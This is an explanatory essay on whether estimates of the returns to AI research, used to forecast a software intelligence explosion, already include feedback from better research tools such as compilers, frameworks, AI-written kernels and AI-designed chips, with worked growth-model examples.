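# Whether past returns to AI research already include feedback from improving research tools

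## What do estimates of the returns to AI research measure?

The returns to research are the progress a field gets from a given increase in research effort. For AI research, economists and forecasters usually express them as r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the cumulative human effort to improve it. They estimate r from the record of human researchers, then use it to forecast how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research.

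Those forecasts are very sensitive to r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that software efficiency first doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress keeps slowing. If r is 3, they take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from recent central estimates of r, which are somewhat above 1. They calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared.

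Estimating r requires a measure of research effort, usually the number of researchers. A researcher who worked on image recognition in 2012 and one who worked on language models in 2023 each count as one, even though the second had much faster processors, mature programming frameworks and an AI assistant that could complete lines of code. Some of those tools were better because of earlier AI research. An estimate may therefore credit extra researchers with progress that came from better tools, and part of that progress may have come from AI research already speeding itself up. Whether this undermines the forecasts depends on what r measures and how forecasters use it to make claims about automated research.

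### Efficiency, effort and the Jones law

The output side of the calculation is algorithmic efficiency, written A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well by a factor of 700. By this measure, A doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

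To connect A with effort, most of this literature borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. It reads:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort at a given moment. The other three symbols are constants.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage increase in the rate of discovery from one percent more research effort at a given moment. People working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, a problem Ord (2026) calls "stepping on toes" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50% faster.

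The difficulty parameter, β, describes how fast further proportional improvement gets harder as A rises. Ord calls this increasing difficulty "fishing out". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of ideas that AI researchers have already found: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Each idea could be discovered only once. If β is 0.5, the same effort yields growth about 30 percent slower after A has doubled.

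Cunningham and colleagues point out that a higher level of A could make further improvements either harder or easier. Because β is a single exponent, it measures only the net effect, not depletion alone. If a more efficient training method also makes experiments cheaper, for example, researchers can try more ideas, which lowers β. An estimate of β from historical data could therefore include some feedback from better tools, even if nobody set out to measure it.

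The last constant, θ, converts effort into progress. Ord describes its counterpart in his version of the equation as the productivity per researcher. Treating θ as fixed over time is quite a strong assumption for a field whose tools changed so much. Any increase in each researcher's output from better tools must therefore appear either in E, if whoever measures E adjusts for it, or in the estimates of the other parameters.

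### How growth rates reveal r

The ratio r = λ/β determines most of the forecasts. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β, as long as the field is in balanced growth, meaning that effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate.

The derivation is short. Take logarithms of both sides of the Jones law:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ log E − β log A

Now ask how each side changes over time. In balanced growth the growth rate of A is constant, so the left side does not change. Neither does θ. The logarithm of E rises at the growth rate of E, and the logarithm of A rises at the growth rate of A. That leaves:

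0 = λ × (growth rate of E) − β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

Effort has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If A grew faster than this for a while, difficulty would rise faster than new effort could offset, and A's growth would slow until the two balanced again.

This also explains the definition in terms of doublings. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort soon grows at the same rate. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort is then the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

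In a hypothetical field, efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve. Over three years, efficiency doubles four times and the number of researchers doubles three times, so r = 4/3 ≈ 1.33. These growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so they fit both a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.75 and one with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.45.

The result of this procedure is best called the measured r, which is growth in efficiency divided by growth in whatever the study counted as effort. It equals the true r only if the count grew in step with real research effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that this is hard to ensure, because a count of researchers can miss work in neighbouring fields, better machines and scientific equipment, and growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. They cite an example from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the economists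 who made r a standard measure of research productivity. Bloom's group wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. They dropped it because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to make light cheaper, and they could not work out how to build a series that captured all the relevant research.

AI software research may well lack a single, easily measured input, which would make its returns hard to estimate. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds that estimates of these returns for three areas of AI range from below 1 to above 1, and it describes the measures of both inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

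### Why r = 1 is the threshold

While humans do the research, nothing special happens at r = 1. Fields with r = 0.5 and r = 5 can both progress at a steady exponential rate as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. With a higher r, the same growth in researchers produces more progress.

This changes with full automation, the point at which AI can do every task of AI research without human labour. Forecasters sometimes need a more concrete definition, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Whatever the starting number, further research labour no longer comes from hiring after automation but, on a fixed stock of chips, from A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same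 chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Research effort is then proportional to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes this substitution in the Jones law, and so do Chan and colleagues. The result is:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, each rise in A makes A grow faster. If λ is smaller, each rise in A makes it grow more slowly. If they are equal, growth stays exponential.

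Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the second requires 6, which two researchers finish in three months, and the third requires 18, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles.

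Now suppose each doubling requires only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling takes 3 papers, or a month and a half, and the third takes 4.5 papers, or a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, so the model must break down before then.

| Papers for each new doubling, relative to the last | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for the first three doublings | Implied r |
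|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

The accelerating case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI software improves, with no growth in hardware or human labour. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues reply that automation may not lead to an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input limits the feedback loop.

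We also can't infer much about speed from r crossing the threshold. In the invented field above, r is 1.33 whichever pair of parameters is right, but after automation each doubling would take 84 percent as long as the last with λ = 1, and 90 percent as long with λ = 0.6. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. A λ above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, the opposite of stepping on toes. The data are limited enough that this could be noise, but an uncounted input that grew alongside the number of researchers could produce the same result.

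The simple threshold leaves out some factors unrelated to tools. Epoch AI notes that it treats thinking as the only input, though experiments probably matter a great deal too. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore adds the condition that AI labour must be able to substitute for computing power in research. The number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on how efficiently a model runs, but existing estimates of r for AI research are based on how efficiently a model trains, as Chan and colleagues observe. A more efficient training method gives a developer a better AI researcher but does not directly provide a second one, so forecasters must also assume how many ordinary researchers the better one is worth.

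### From human researchers to AI researchers

All of this requires a value of r for automated research, but nobody has observed fully automated research. Eth and Davidson argue that r can be measured in advance. Today it describes how software responds to cumulative human effort. After full automation, they write, "we'll simply be in the special case" where AI systems do the work.

Cunningham and colleagues do the same thing more formally. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity called research effort, and they assume that only this total affects the rate of improvement. Under that assumption, a unit of effort has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a machine, so forecasters can use historical data on people to calibrate a forecast about AI.

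There is some support for extrapolating from human research. The Jones law describes a broad pattern in which exponentially growing research inputs go with exponentially growing outputs, and Eth and Davidson find versions of it in solar panels, transistors and the whole economy. The alternative to extrapolating is mostly guesswork. But Eth and Davidson also say their formula is one of the likelier places for a mistaken assumption that would overturn their whole analysis. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

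Better research tools complicate this step. In the invented field, efficiency grew sixteenfold while the number of researchers grew eightfold. If better tools also doubled what each researcher got done over the three years, real research effort doubled four times instead of three, and r falls from 1.33 to 1, where progress doesn't accelerate. If the tools improved for reasons outside AI software, for instance because chip makers sold faster processors, a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware wouldn't have that help, and the measured r would be too high. Tools that came out of AI research could also be a problem. An AI system that does the whole job replaces both the researcher and the researcher's coding assistant. A forecaster who leaves the assistant's past contribution inside r, and then adds a growing population of AI researchers, may be counting the same help twice.

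But the history of better tools could equally support the extrapolation. Suppose tools improved because AI software improved, and would keep improving for that reason after automation. Automated researchers would also use compilers and frameworks, and would benefit when those got faster. The measured r then describes what extra researchers achieve while their tools improve, which is the situation automated researchers would be in. Full automation would add a second feedback loop, from better software to more researchers, to the existing one from better software to better tools. A forecaster who removed the effect of better tools from the historical estimate and didn't add it back to the forecast would get too low a number.

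## Which research tools improved, and did AI research improve them?

How a forecast should account for better research tools depends on why the tools improved. Some, such as general-purpose compilers and most processors, improved because of work outside AI. AI researchers built others, including the software frameworks in which they write and train neural networks. More recently, AI systems have begun to improve the tools directly by writing code, producing training data and designing parts of chips.

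Work outside AI doesn't create a feedback loop. When a chip maker's own work makes processors faster, AI researchers benefit, but more AI research won't bring the next speed-up. A framework that AI researchers wrote does create a feedback loop, because past AI research makes further AI research easier. But the framework improves only when engineers work on it, so a better language model doesn't help unless they use it for some of that work. A coding assistant, by contrast, improves as soon as its developer swaps in a better language model, even if nobody changes anything else.

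Tools can save running time (how long a computer takes to finish a job) or researchers' time. Running time is much easier to measure, but researchers' time is probably more important for estimates of r based on counts of people.

### Compilers and processors

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a processor. Early programmers wrote those instructions themselves, so compilers saved a great deal of tedious work. Compilers also optimise programs, which means rearranging them to run faster.

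In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. This estimate, known as Proebsting's law, comes from a rough calculation. Turning on a compiler's optimisations makes a program run about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and researchers had by then worked on optimisation for about 36 years.

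In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) tested this on standard benchmark programs. Compiler optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over 45 years of compiler research, the gains come to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year, while hardware improved by about 60% a year. The scientific programs are the better guide for AI, since training a neural network mostly uses the same kind of arithmetic. Scott may have understated the gains a little, because the compiler still improved the code somewhat with its optimisations switched off.

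A later blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared a 2010 version of LLVM, a widely used compiler, with a 2020 version. Code compiled with the newer version ran 10–20% faster, a gain of 1–2% a year, but took about twice as long to compile. The experiment took an evening and tested only one graphics library, whose code was already carefully tuned, so it is weak evidence about other programs. But the result agrees with the earlier estimates that general compiler progress is slow.

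None of these figures measures saved labour, and Proebsting suggested that programmer productivity might be a better goal for the field than faster code. Even so, compilers probably distort estimates of r very little. AI researchers already had good compilers in 2012, and because the measured r depends on growth rates, a tool that was equally helpful throughout the period has no effect on it.

Processors, by contrast, improved enormously over the same period. AI researchers benefited most from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and were first developed for graphics. Most of the improvement in processors came from the chip industry. The improvement affects AI research mainly by increasing the computing power available for experiments, which needs to be considered separately.

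### Numerical libraries and automatic differentiation

A numerical library is a collection of fast, ready-made routines for common calculations, such as multiplying matrices. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues at NVIDIA (2014), in *cuDNN*, introduced such a library for neural networks on the company's GPUs. Before then, researchers who wanted good performance had to write and tune their own kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, and do it again whenever a new type of processor came out. Adding cuDNN to Caffe, an early framework, made it 36% faster on a standard model. The library also saved researchers the time they would have spent writing kernels, but nobody has a comparable number for that saving.

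With automatic differentiation, researchers no longer had to do the calculus for training a neural network themselves. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the error changes as that parameter changes. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) write in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that researchers with a new model used to spend considerable effort working out these derivatives by hand and then coding them, which was slow and prone to mistakes.

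An automatic differentiation program instead breaks the calculation into elementary steps, each with a known derivative, and combines them with the chain rule. The survey's example is the function

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. To find how y changes with x₁, the program records a derivative next to each intermediate value:

| Step | Value | Derivative with respect to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
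| ln(x₁) | 0.693 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 10 | x₂ = 5 |
| sin(x₂) | −0.959 | 0 |
| y | 0.693 + 10 + 0.959 = 11.652 | 0.5 + 5 − 0 = 5.5 |

So raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises y by about 0.055. This version, called forward mode, needs a separate pass for every input, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. Reverse mode first runs the whole calculation, then works backwards from the result to get every derivative in one pass. In the example, that pass also gives the derivative with respect to x₂, which is 2 − cos(5), or about 1.72. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a special case of reverse mode.

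Reverse mode also saves a lot of running time. On a test function with 50 inputs, Baydin and colleagues found that reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the function, while estimating the derivatives by nudging each input in turn took almost 29 times as long as evaluating it.

It is hard to say whether AI research deserves the credit for automatic differentiation. The ideas date from the 1950s, and the first program to run reverse mode fully automatically appeared in 1980. AI researchers reinvented backpropagation several times before it became famous in 1986, and for decades afterwards the fields of AI and automatic differentiation remained largely unaware of each other. The mathematics therefore came partly from outside AI, but AI researchers did most of the work of building it into neural network software.

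### Frameworks, shared resources and automated search

AI researchers call that software a framework. It combines automatic differentiation, fast kernels and standard building blocks for neural networks, so a researcher can describe a model in a few dozen lines of code and start training it.

Researchers in Montreal began developing one of the first such tools, Theano, in 2008. A user writes a mathematical expression in Python, and Theano works out the derivatives, simplifies the expression and compiles it (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, *Theano*, 2016). The user can switch the same code between an ordinary processor and a GPU by changing one setting. About 250 developers contributed to Theano.

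Theano and Google's TensorFlow both required the researcher to lay out the entire calculation in advance. This let the framework optimise the whole calculation at once, but it made mistakes hard to find. PyTorch, which came mainly from Facebook's AI researchers, runs each line immediately, so researchers can inspect intermediate results with ordinary debugging tools. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *PyTorch* that they would accept code that ran 10% slower if it made the framework much simpler to use, but not code that ran 100% slower. A benchmark of running time would show only the slowdown from that choice.

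PyTorch spread quickly, and 296 papers submitted to one major AI conference in 2019 mentioned it. Researchers evidently found it useful, but adoption figures don't measure how many hours it saved them. This is a problem for estimates of r, because frameworks improved a great deal over the relevant years and there is no good data series measuring how much.

Shared datasets and models save work too. Teams that use a public dataset don't have to collect and label their own examples, and teams that start with an already trained model don't have to train one from scratch. Paszke and colleagues also credit the large collection of free Python packages, which let researchers reuse other people's code for tasks such as preparing data and plotting results. One team's work can help thousands of others, so each researcher has more shared tools to use as the field grows. This could be one reason some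 estimates of λ are above 1.

Researchers have also automated some of their trial and error. Someone training a network has to choose its architecture (how its parts fit together) and settings such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be. A simple program can try hundreds of combinations overnight. This saves researchers' time but uses more computing power. Better AI does not improve the program unless a neural network proposes what to try next, as in some architecture searches from 2016 onwards.

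### Tools that AI systems improved

Thomas Woodside began collecting cases in which AI systems contributed to AI progress with a July 2022 post, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*. A follow-up that December, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, listed eleven examples from that year. By October 2023 the full catalogue, Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023), had 39 entries. A selection gives an idea of the range:

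| Date | What the AI system did | What it improved |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A neural network searched for architectures for other networks | Model design |
| 2016 | AI helped to run data-centre cooling | Cost of computing power |
| 2021 | GitHub Copilot suggested code to programmers | Researchers' time |
| June 2022 | OpenAI's language models helped people find flaws in other language models | Model evaluation |
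| July 2022 | Google's machine-learning system optimised a compiler | Running time |
| October 2022 | A DeepMind system found faster ways to multiply matrices | Running time |
| December 2022 | Anthropic's language models gave feedback that people would otherwise have given | Training data |
| April 2023 | GPT-4 searched for neural network architectures | Model design |
| May 2023 | Language models helped to automate machine-learning experiments | Researchers' time |

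The catalogue helps date these methods, but it doesn't show how much they mattered. Most entries are research papers, and a paper can show that a method works without any developer using it on a leading model. Three of the ten newest entries are about using language models to write better prompts, which is quite different from designing a chip. Woodside also warns that the list is incomplete. In nearly all the cases listed, people decided what to try and applied the results.

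AI-written training data, also called synthetic data, is one of the methods that spread. In several of the 2022 papers, a language model produces many answers or example tasks, a filter removes the bad ones, and researchers train a model on the rest. In one, Google and University of Illinois researchers had a model answer each question repeatedly and kept the majority answer. Synthetic data replaces some of the labour of people who write and rate examples. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly important in AI research. A better model writes better examples, so the method improves as models improve.

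### How much AI-written code saves

The best evidence of savings in a frontier system comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent made an important kernel used to train Gemini itself 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

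These are small gains in running time, though 1% of the cost of training a frontier model is a lot of money. The gain in researchers' time looks much bigger. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The saving from a faster kernel could be counted twice. A faster kernel is a better research tool because it makes later experiments cheaper, but it also lowers the cost of training the next model. A study that measures software efficiency by cost or training time would already count that saving as research output.

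Other reports of AI-written kernels contain far larger speed-ups, and most of the difference seems to come from starting with less optimized code. *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels that ran 5.13 times as fast as PyTorch's own on one set of test problems. The same method raised overall speed by 2.12% over an NVIDIA system for running language models, which specialists had already tuned. The two tests used different chips, so they aren't strictly comparable, but applying the first number to a frontier developer would probably greatly overstate the speed-up.

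Testing a kernel by itself can also mislead. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that kernels that looked correct and fast in isolation could behave differently inside a working language model, so they accepted only changes that passed tests in the full model. Their system made ten language-model workloads run 3.9 times as fast on average on one type of GPU and 7 times as fast on a newer one. Gains this large suggest that the original programs left a lot of room for improvement.

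Meta uses AI-written kernels in production to run the models that choose which advertisements people see. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by the team that built the system, reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over standard PyTorch code. Tuning a kernel for one kind of chip used to take an expert two to eight weeks, and development now takes hours. Meta runs its models on several kinds of chip, so many kernels might not have existed without automation. The advertising models are very large commercial systems, but they aren't frontier language models.

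Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an unusually direct test of whether a tool gets better because the AI does. The company gives each new model the same task, which is to make a small AI model's training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, a small training program has much more room for speedups than the code behind Gemini, which engineers had been tuning for years.

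Coding assistants now affect far more of the work than kernels do. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The share of code doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, which is harder to determine.

### Chips that AI helped to design

AI systems have also helped design the chips that AI runs on. Google's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip, a job that took human designers a lot of trial and error. It learned through reinforcement learning, by trying many layouts and receiving a reward for good ones. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip contributed to three generations of the company's AI processors, called TPUs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that it placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, using 3.2%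 less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks in Trillium, a later generation, using 6.2% less.

Shorter wires help, but 6.2% less wire doesn't make a chip 6.2% faster. Researchers also dispute how good AlphaChip is. A paper at a 2023 chip-design conference questioned its performance claims, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the critics had not run the method as published. Google's repeated use of the layouts is decent evidence that they are good enough for real chips, but weaker evidence that they are much better than the best alternatives.

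NVIDIA has used reinforcement learning to design smaller components. It counts nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits in its Hopper GPUs, which developers widely used to train frontier models. One such circuit, which adds two numbers, takes up 25% less space than the equivalent from standard design software, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Another NVIDIA system lays out the standard building blocks of a chip overnight on a single GPU, a job that previously took eight engineers about ten months. As with kernels, the documented savings in engineers' time are larger than the improvements to the product.

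Systems like AlphaChip are specialised programs for arranging circuits, and better language models don't improve them. AlphaEvolve does depend on language models, and Google DeepMind expects it to improve as they do. It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU in 2025, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it also found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had previously taken people months. Feedback from general AI progress to chip design therefore seems quite new. It is also slow, because a better circuit doesn't help until a manufacturer has built the chip.

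Before about 2021, better tools for AI research came overwhelmingly from the chip industry, general software and AI researchers' own engineering. AI systems made only scattered contributions before then, and they did not play a large role in writing frontier developers' code until 2025. An estimate of r based on data up to 2023 could therefore reflect a good deal of help from better tools, but not much of that help came from AI systems improving their own successors.

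## How do better tools enter a returns estimate?

The Jones law has no term for better tools. The simplest repair is to replace the number of researchers, L, with qL, where tool quality, q, is the factor by which tools multiply one researcher's output. If q rises from 1 to 2, one person gets through as much research as two people used to. The law then reads:

growth rate of A = θ × (qL)^λ × A^(−β)

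The derivation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate. Because the true r is known in this example, it shows how far off a study that counts only researchers would be.

Treating a doubling of q like a doubling of L is a simplification, because two people can duplicate each other's work and one person with better tools mostly can't. Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion similarly distinguishes between the number of researchers and their speed. In one of its calculations, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. The example below avoids the problem by setting λ to 1, which assumes that extra people don't duplicate work either.

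### Tools that improve for outside reasons

Effort now grows at the combined rate of researchers and tools, so in balanced growth:

λ × (growth of L + growth of q) = β × growth of A

Dividing by β gives the growth of efficiency:

growth of A = r × (growth of L + growth of q)

A study that counts only researchers divides the growth of A by the growth of L. If tools improve for reasons unrelated to AI software, it finds:

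measured r = r × (1 + growth of q / growth of L)

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.25, so the true r is 0.8. The number of researchers grows at 0.50 a year and tool quality at 0.15 a year. These are continuous rates, so the number of researchers multiplies by about 1.65 each year and tool quality by about 1.16. Real effort then grows at 0.65 a year, and efficiency grows at 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 a year, doubling every 16 months. The study divides 0.52 by 0.50 and reports a measured r of 1.04. This is just above the threshold for acceleration, although the true r is well below it.

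The error would be larger if λ were below 1 and the duplication penalty did not apply to better tools. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, the true r is still 0.8, but the same growth in researchers and tools would produce a measured r of 1.2.

A given rate of tool improvement distorts the estimate less in a field that is hiring quickly, and frontier AI companies have hired very quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by laboratory staff growth of 0.86 a year to get 1.07. Adding the example's tool growth of 0.15 to the staff growth would lower that to 0.91, and tool growth of only 0.06 a year would lower it to 1. Estimates this close to the threshold of 1 can't support a firm conclusion about acceleration if they leave out tools and the tools came from outside.

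### Tools that improve with AI software

Now suppose that tools improve because AI software does. The simplest assumption is a constant elasticity, q = A^ψ. The exponent ψ is the tool feedback strength, so a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes tools ψ percent better. Tool quality then grows at ψ times the growth rate of A, and the balanced growth equation becomes:

growth of A = r × (growth of L + ψ × growth of A)

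Efficiency growth now appears on both sides, because better software makes better tools and better tools make better software. Collecting the terms gives:

growth of A × (1 − rψ) = r × growth of L

and therefore

measured r = r / (1 − rψ)

This requires rψ to be below 1. Above that value, AI progress would speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers, and the steady growth the estimate depends on could not exist.

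To match the earlier growth rates, ψ has to be 0.15/0.52, or about 0.29. Then rψ is 0.23, and the measured r is 0.8/0.77, which is again 1.04.

| | Tools improve from outside | Tools improve with AI software |
|---|---|---|
| True r | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Growth of researchers per year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth of tool quality per year | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tool feedback strength, ψ | 0 | 0.29 |
| Growth of efficiency per year | 0.52 | 0.52 |
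| Measured r | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The two cases differ in why q grew, but the same data fit both. Even a perfect record of tool quality would not distinguish them, because q grows at 0.15 a year in each.

If a researcher fits the Jones law to headcounts alone, the effect of better tools shows up in its parameters. When tools improve independently of A, θ drifts upwards by 0.15 a year. When tools improve with A, the law keeps its usual form with a constant θ, but the study would estimate the difficulty parameter as β − λψ, or about 0.96, instead of 1.25, so ideas would seem to get harder to find more slowly than they really do. On a smooth exponential path, the researcher couldn't tell an upward drift in θ from a lower β.

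The two cases would produce different efficiency growth if hiring changed pace. Suppose the growth rate of researchers doubled to 1.00 a year and stayed there. With outside tools, efficiency growth would settle at 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92 a year. With tools that depend on AI software, it would settle at 1.04, because faster software progress would also speed up the tools. Hiring at AI laboratories did accelerate after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so in principle somebody could test which case holds.

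In practice the data are far too poor to distinguish the two predictions, which differ by 13%. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten between sources, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least fit the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect, and they find that often no available measure does. In those cases, the data also can't show why research tools improved.

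So arguments for either account have to rest mostly on the history of particular tools. Frameworks such as PyTorch don't fit either account neatly, because they improve only when engineers work on them.

To include this in the example, suppose that each 1% rise in the field's cumulative research work makes its tools 0.3% better. Cumulative work grows at 0.50 a year, so tools improve at 0.15 a year, and the measured r is again 1.04. After full automation, AI engineers would do the same work on the frameworks, and their number would rise each time software improved. Such tools therefore behave much more like those that improve with AI software than like processors, even though no AI system helped to build them.

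### What happens after full automation

After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. In Ord's formulation, the rate of discovery (how much efficiency the field adds per month) is then proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. This exponent is the total elasticity of discovery with respect to A. When λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and progress accelerates.

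If the outside tools in the example stop improving when automation arrives, the exponent is 1 + 1 − 1.25 = 0.75. Progress then slows, with each doubling of efficiency taking 19% longer than the one before. A forecast based on the study's measured r of 1.04 would have been for acceleration.

Freezing the tools makes little difference over the period of an intelligence explosion, even though chip makers and compiler writers would presumably carry on. At the old rate, outside tools would get about 16% better in a year. If they kept improving at that rate indefinitely, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 0.60 a year, barely faster than the 0.52 a year that human researchers achieved. That growth would never become self-sustaining, because it would stop if the outside tools stopped improving.

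If the tools improve with AI software, and help AI researchers as much as they helped people, effort grows with A^(1+ψ). One part comes from more researchers and the other from better tools for each of them. Progress accelerates if λ(1 + ψ) is larger than β, which is the same as:

r(1 + ψ) > 1

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03, so progress accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the last.

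This condition holds exactly when the measured r is above 1. Multiplying out the bracket gives r + rψ > 1, or r > 1 − rψ. Dividing by the right side gives r/(1 − rψ) > 1, where the left side is the measured r. A study that ignored tools would therefore still get the right answer about acceleration, because its estimate includes the tool feedback and that feedback would continue after automation.

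In another case, AI software did improve the tools, but their help doesn't carry over to the forecast. For example, a coding assistant contributed labour, which the forecast already includes in the number of AI researchers. The condition is then r > 1, so progress fizzles at r = 0.8, as it does when outside tools stop improving.

| Why tools improved before automation | Their effect on AI researchers | Total elasticity of discovery after automation | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
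|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside AI | Tools stay as they were | 0.75 | 119% |
| Better AI software | Tools keep improving and help as much as before | 1.04 | 97% |
| Better AI software | AI researchers already supply what the tools did | 0.75 | 119% |

The difference between 119% and 97% compounds with each doubling. If the first doubling after automation took a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold rise in efficiency, would take about 25 months in the slowing cases and about 9 months in the accelerating one, even though all three histories had the same measured r.

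Only some of the improvement in real tools comes from AI software and carries over to AI researchers. In the example, that share would have to be at least 87%, or progress would slow. The required share is this high because the measured r of 1.04 is only slightly above the threshold of 1. Tools can determine whether progress accelerates only when the true r is below 1 and the measured r is above it. If tools grow at 0.3 times the rate of researchers, this requires a measured r between 1 and 1.3. If a study measured an r of 2, the true r would still be above 1.5 with all the help from tools removed.

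The example assumes that doubling efficiency gives a developer twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, and this assumption could matter more than tools. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the number of researchers, mainly because a developer can use it to train a more capable model. Labour would then grow with the square of A, and the total elasticity would be 1.75 even with frozen tools, so progress would accelerate in every row of the table. The estimate combines small machine-learning experiments with studies of human productivity, and Forethought describes this kind of conversion as speculative, so it isn't conclusive. Still, correcting r for tools may not overturn a forecast that also assumes large gains from better models.

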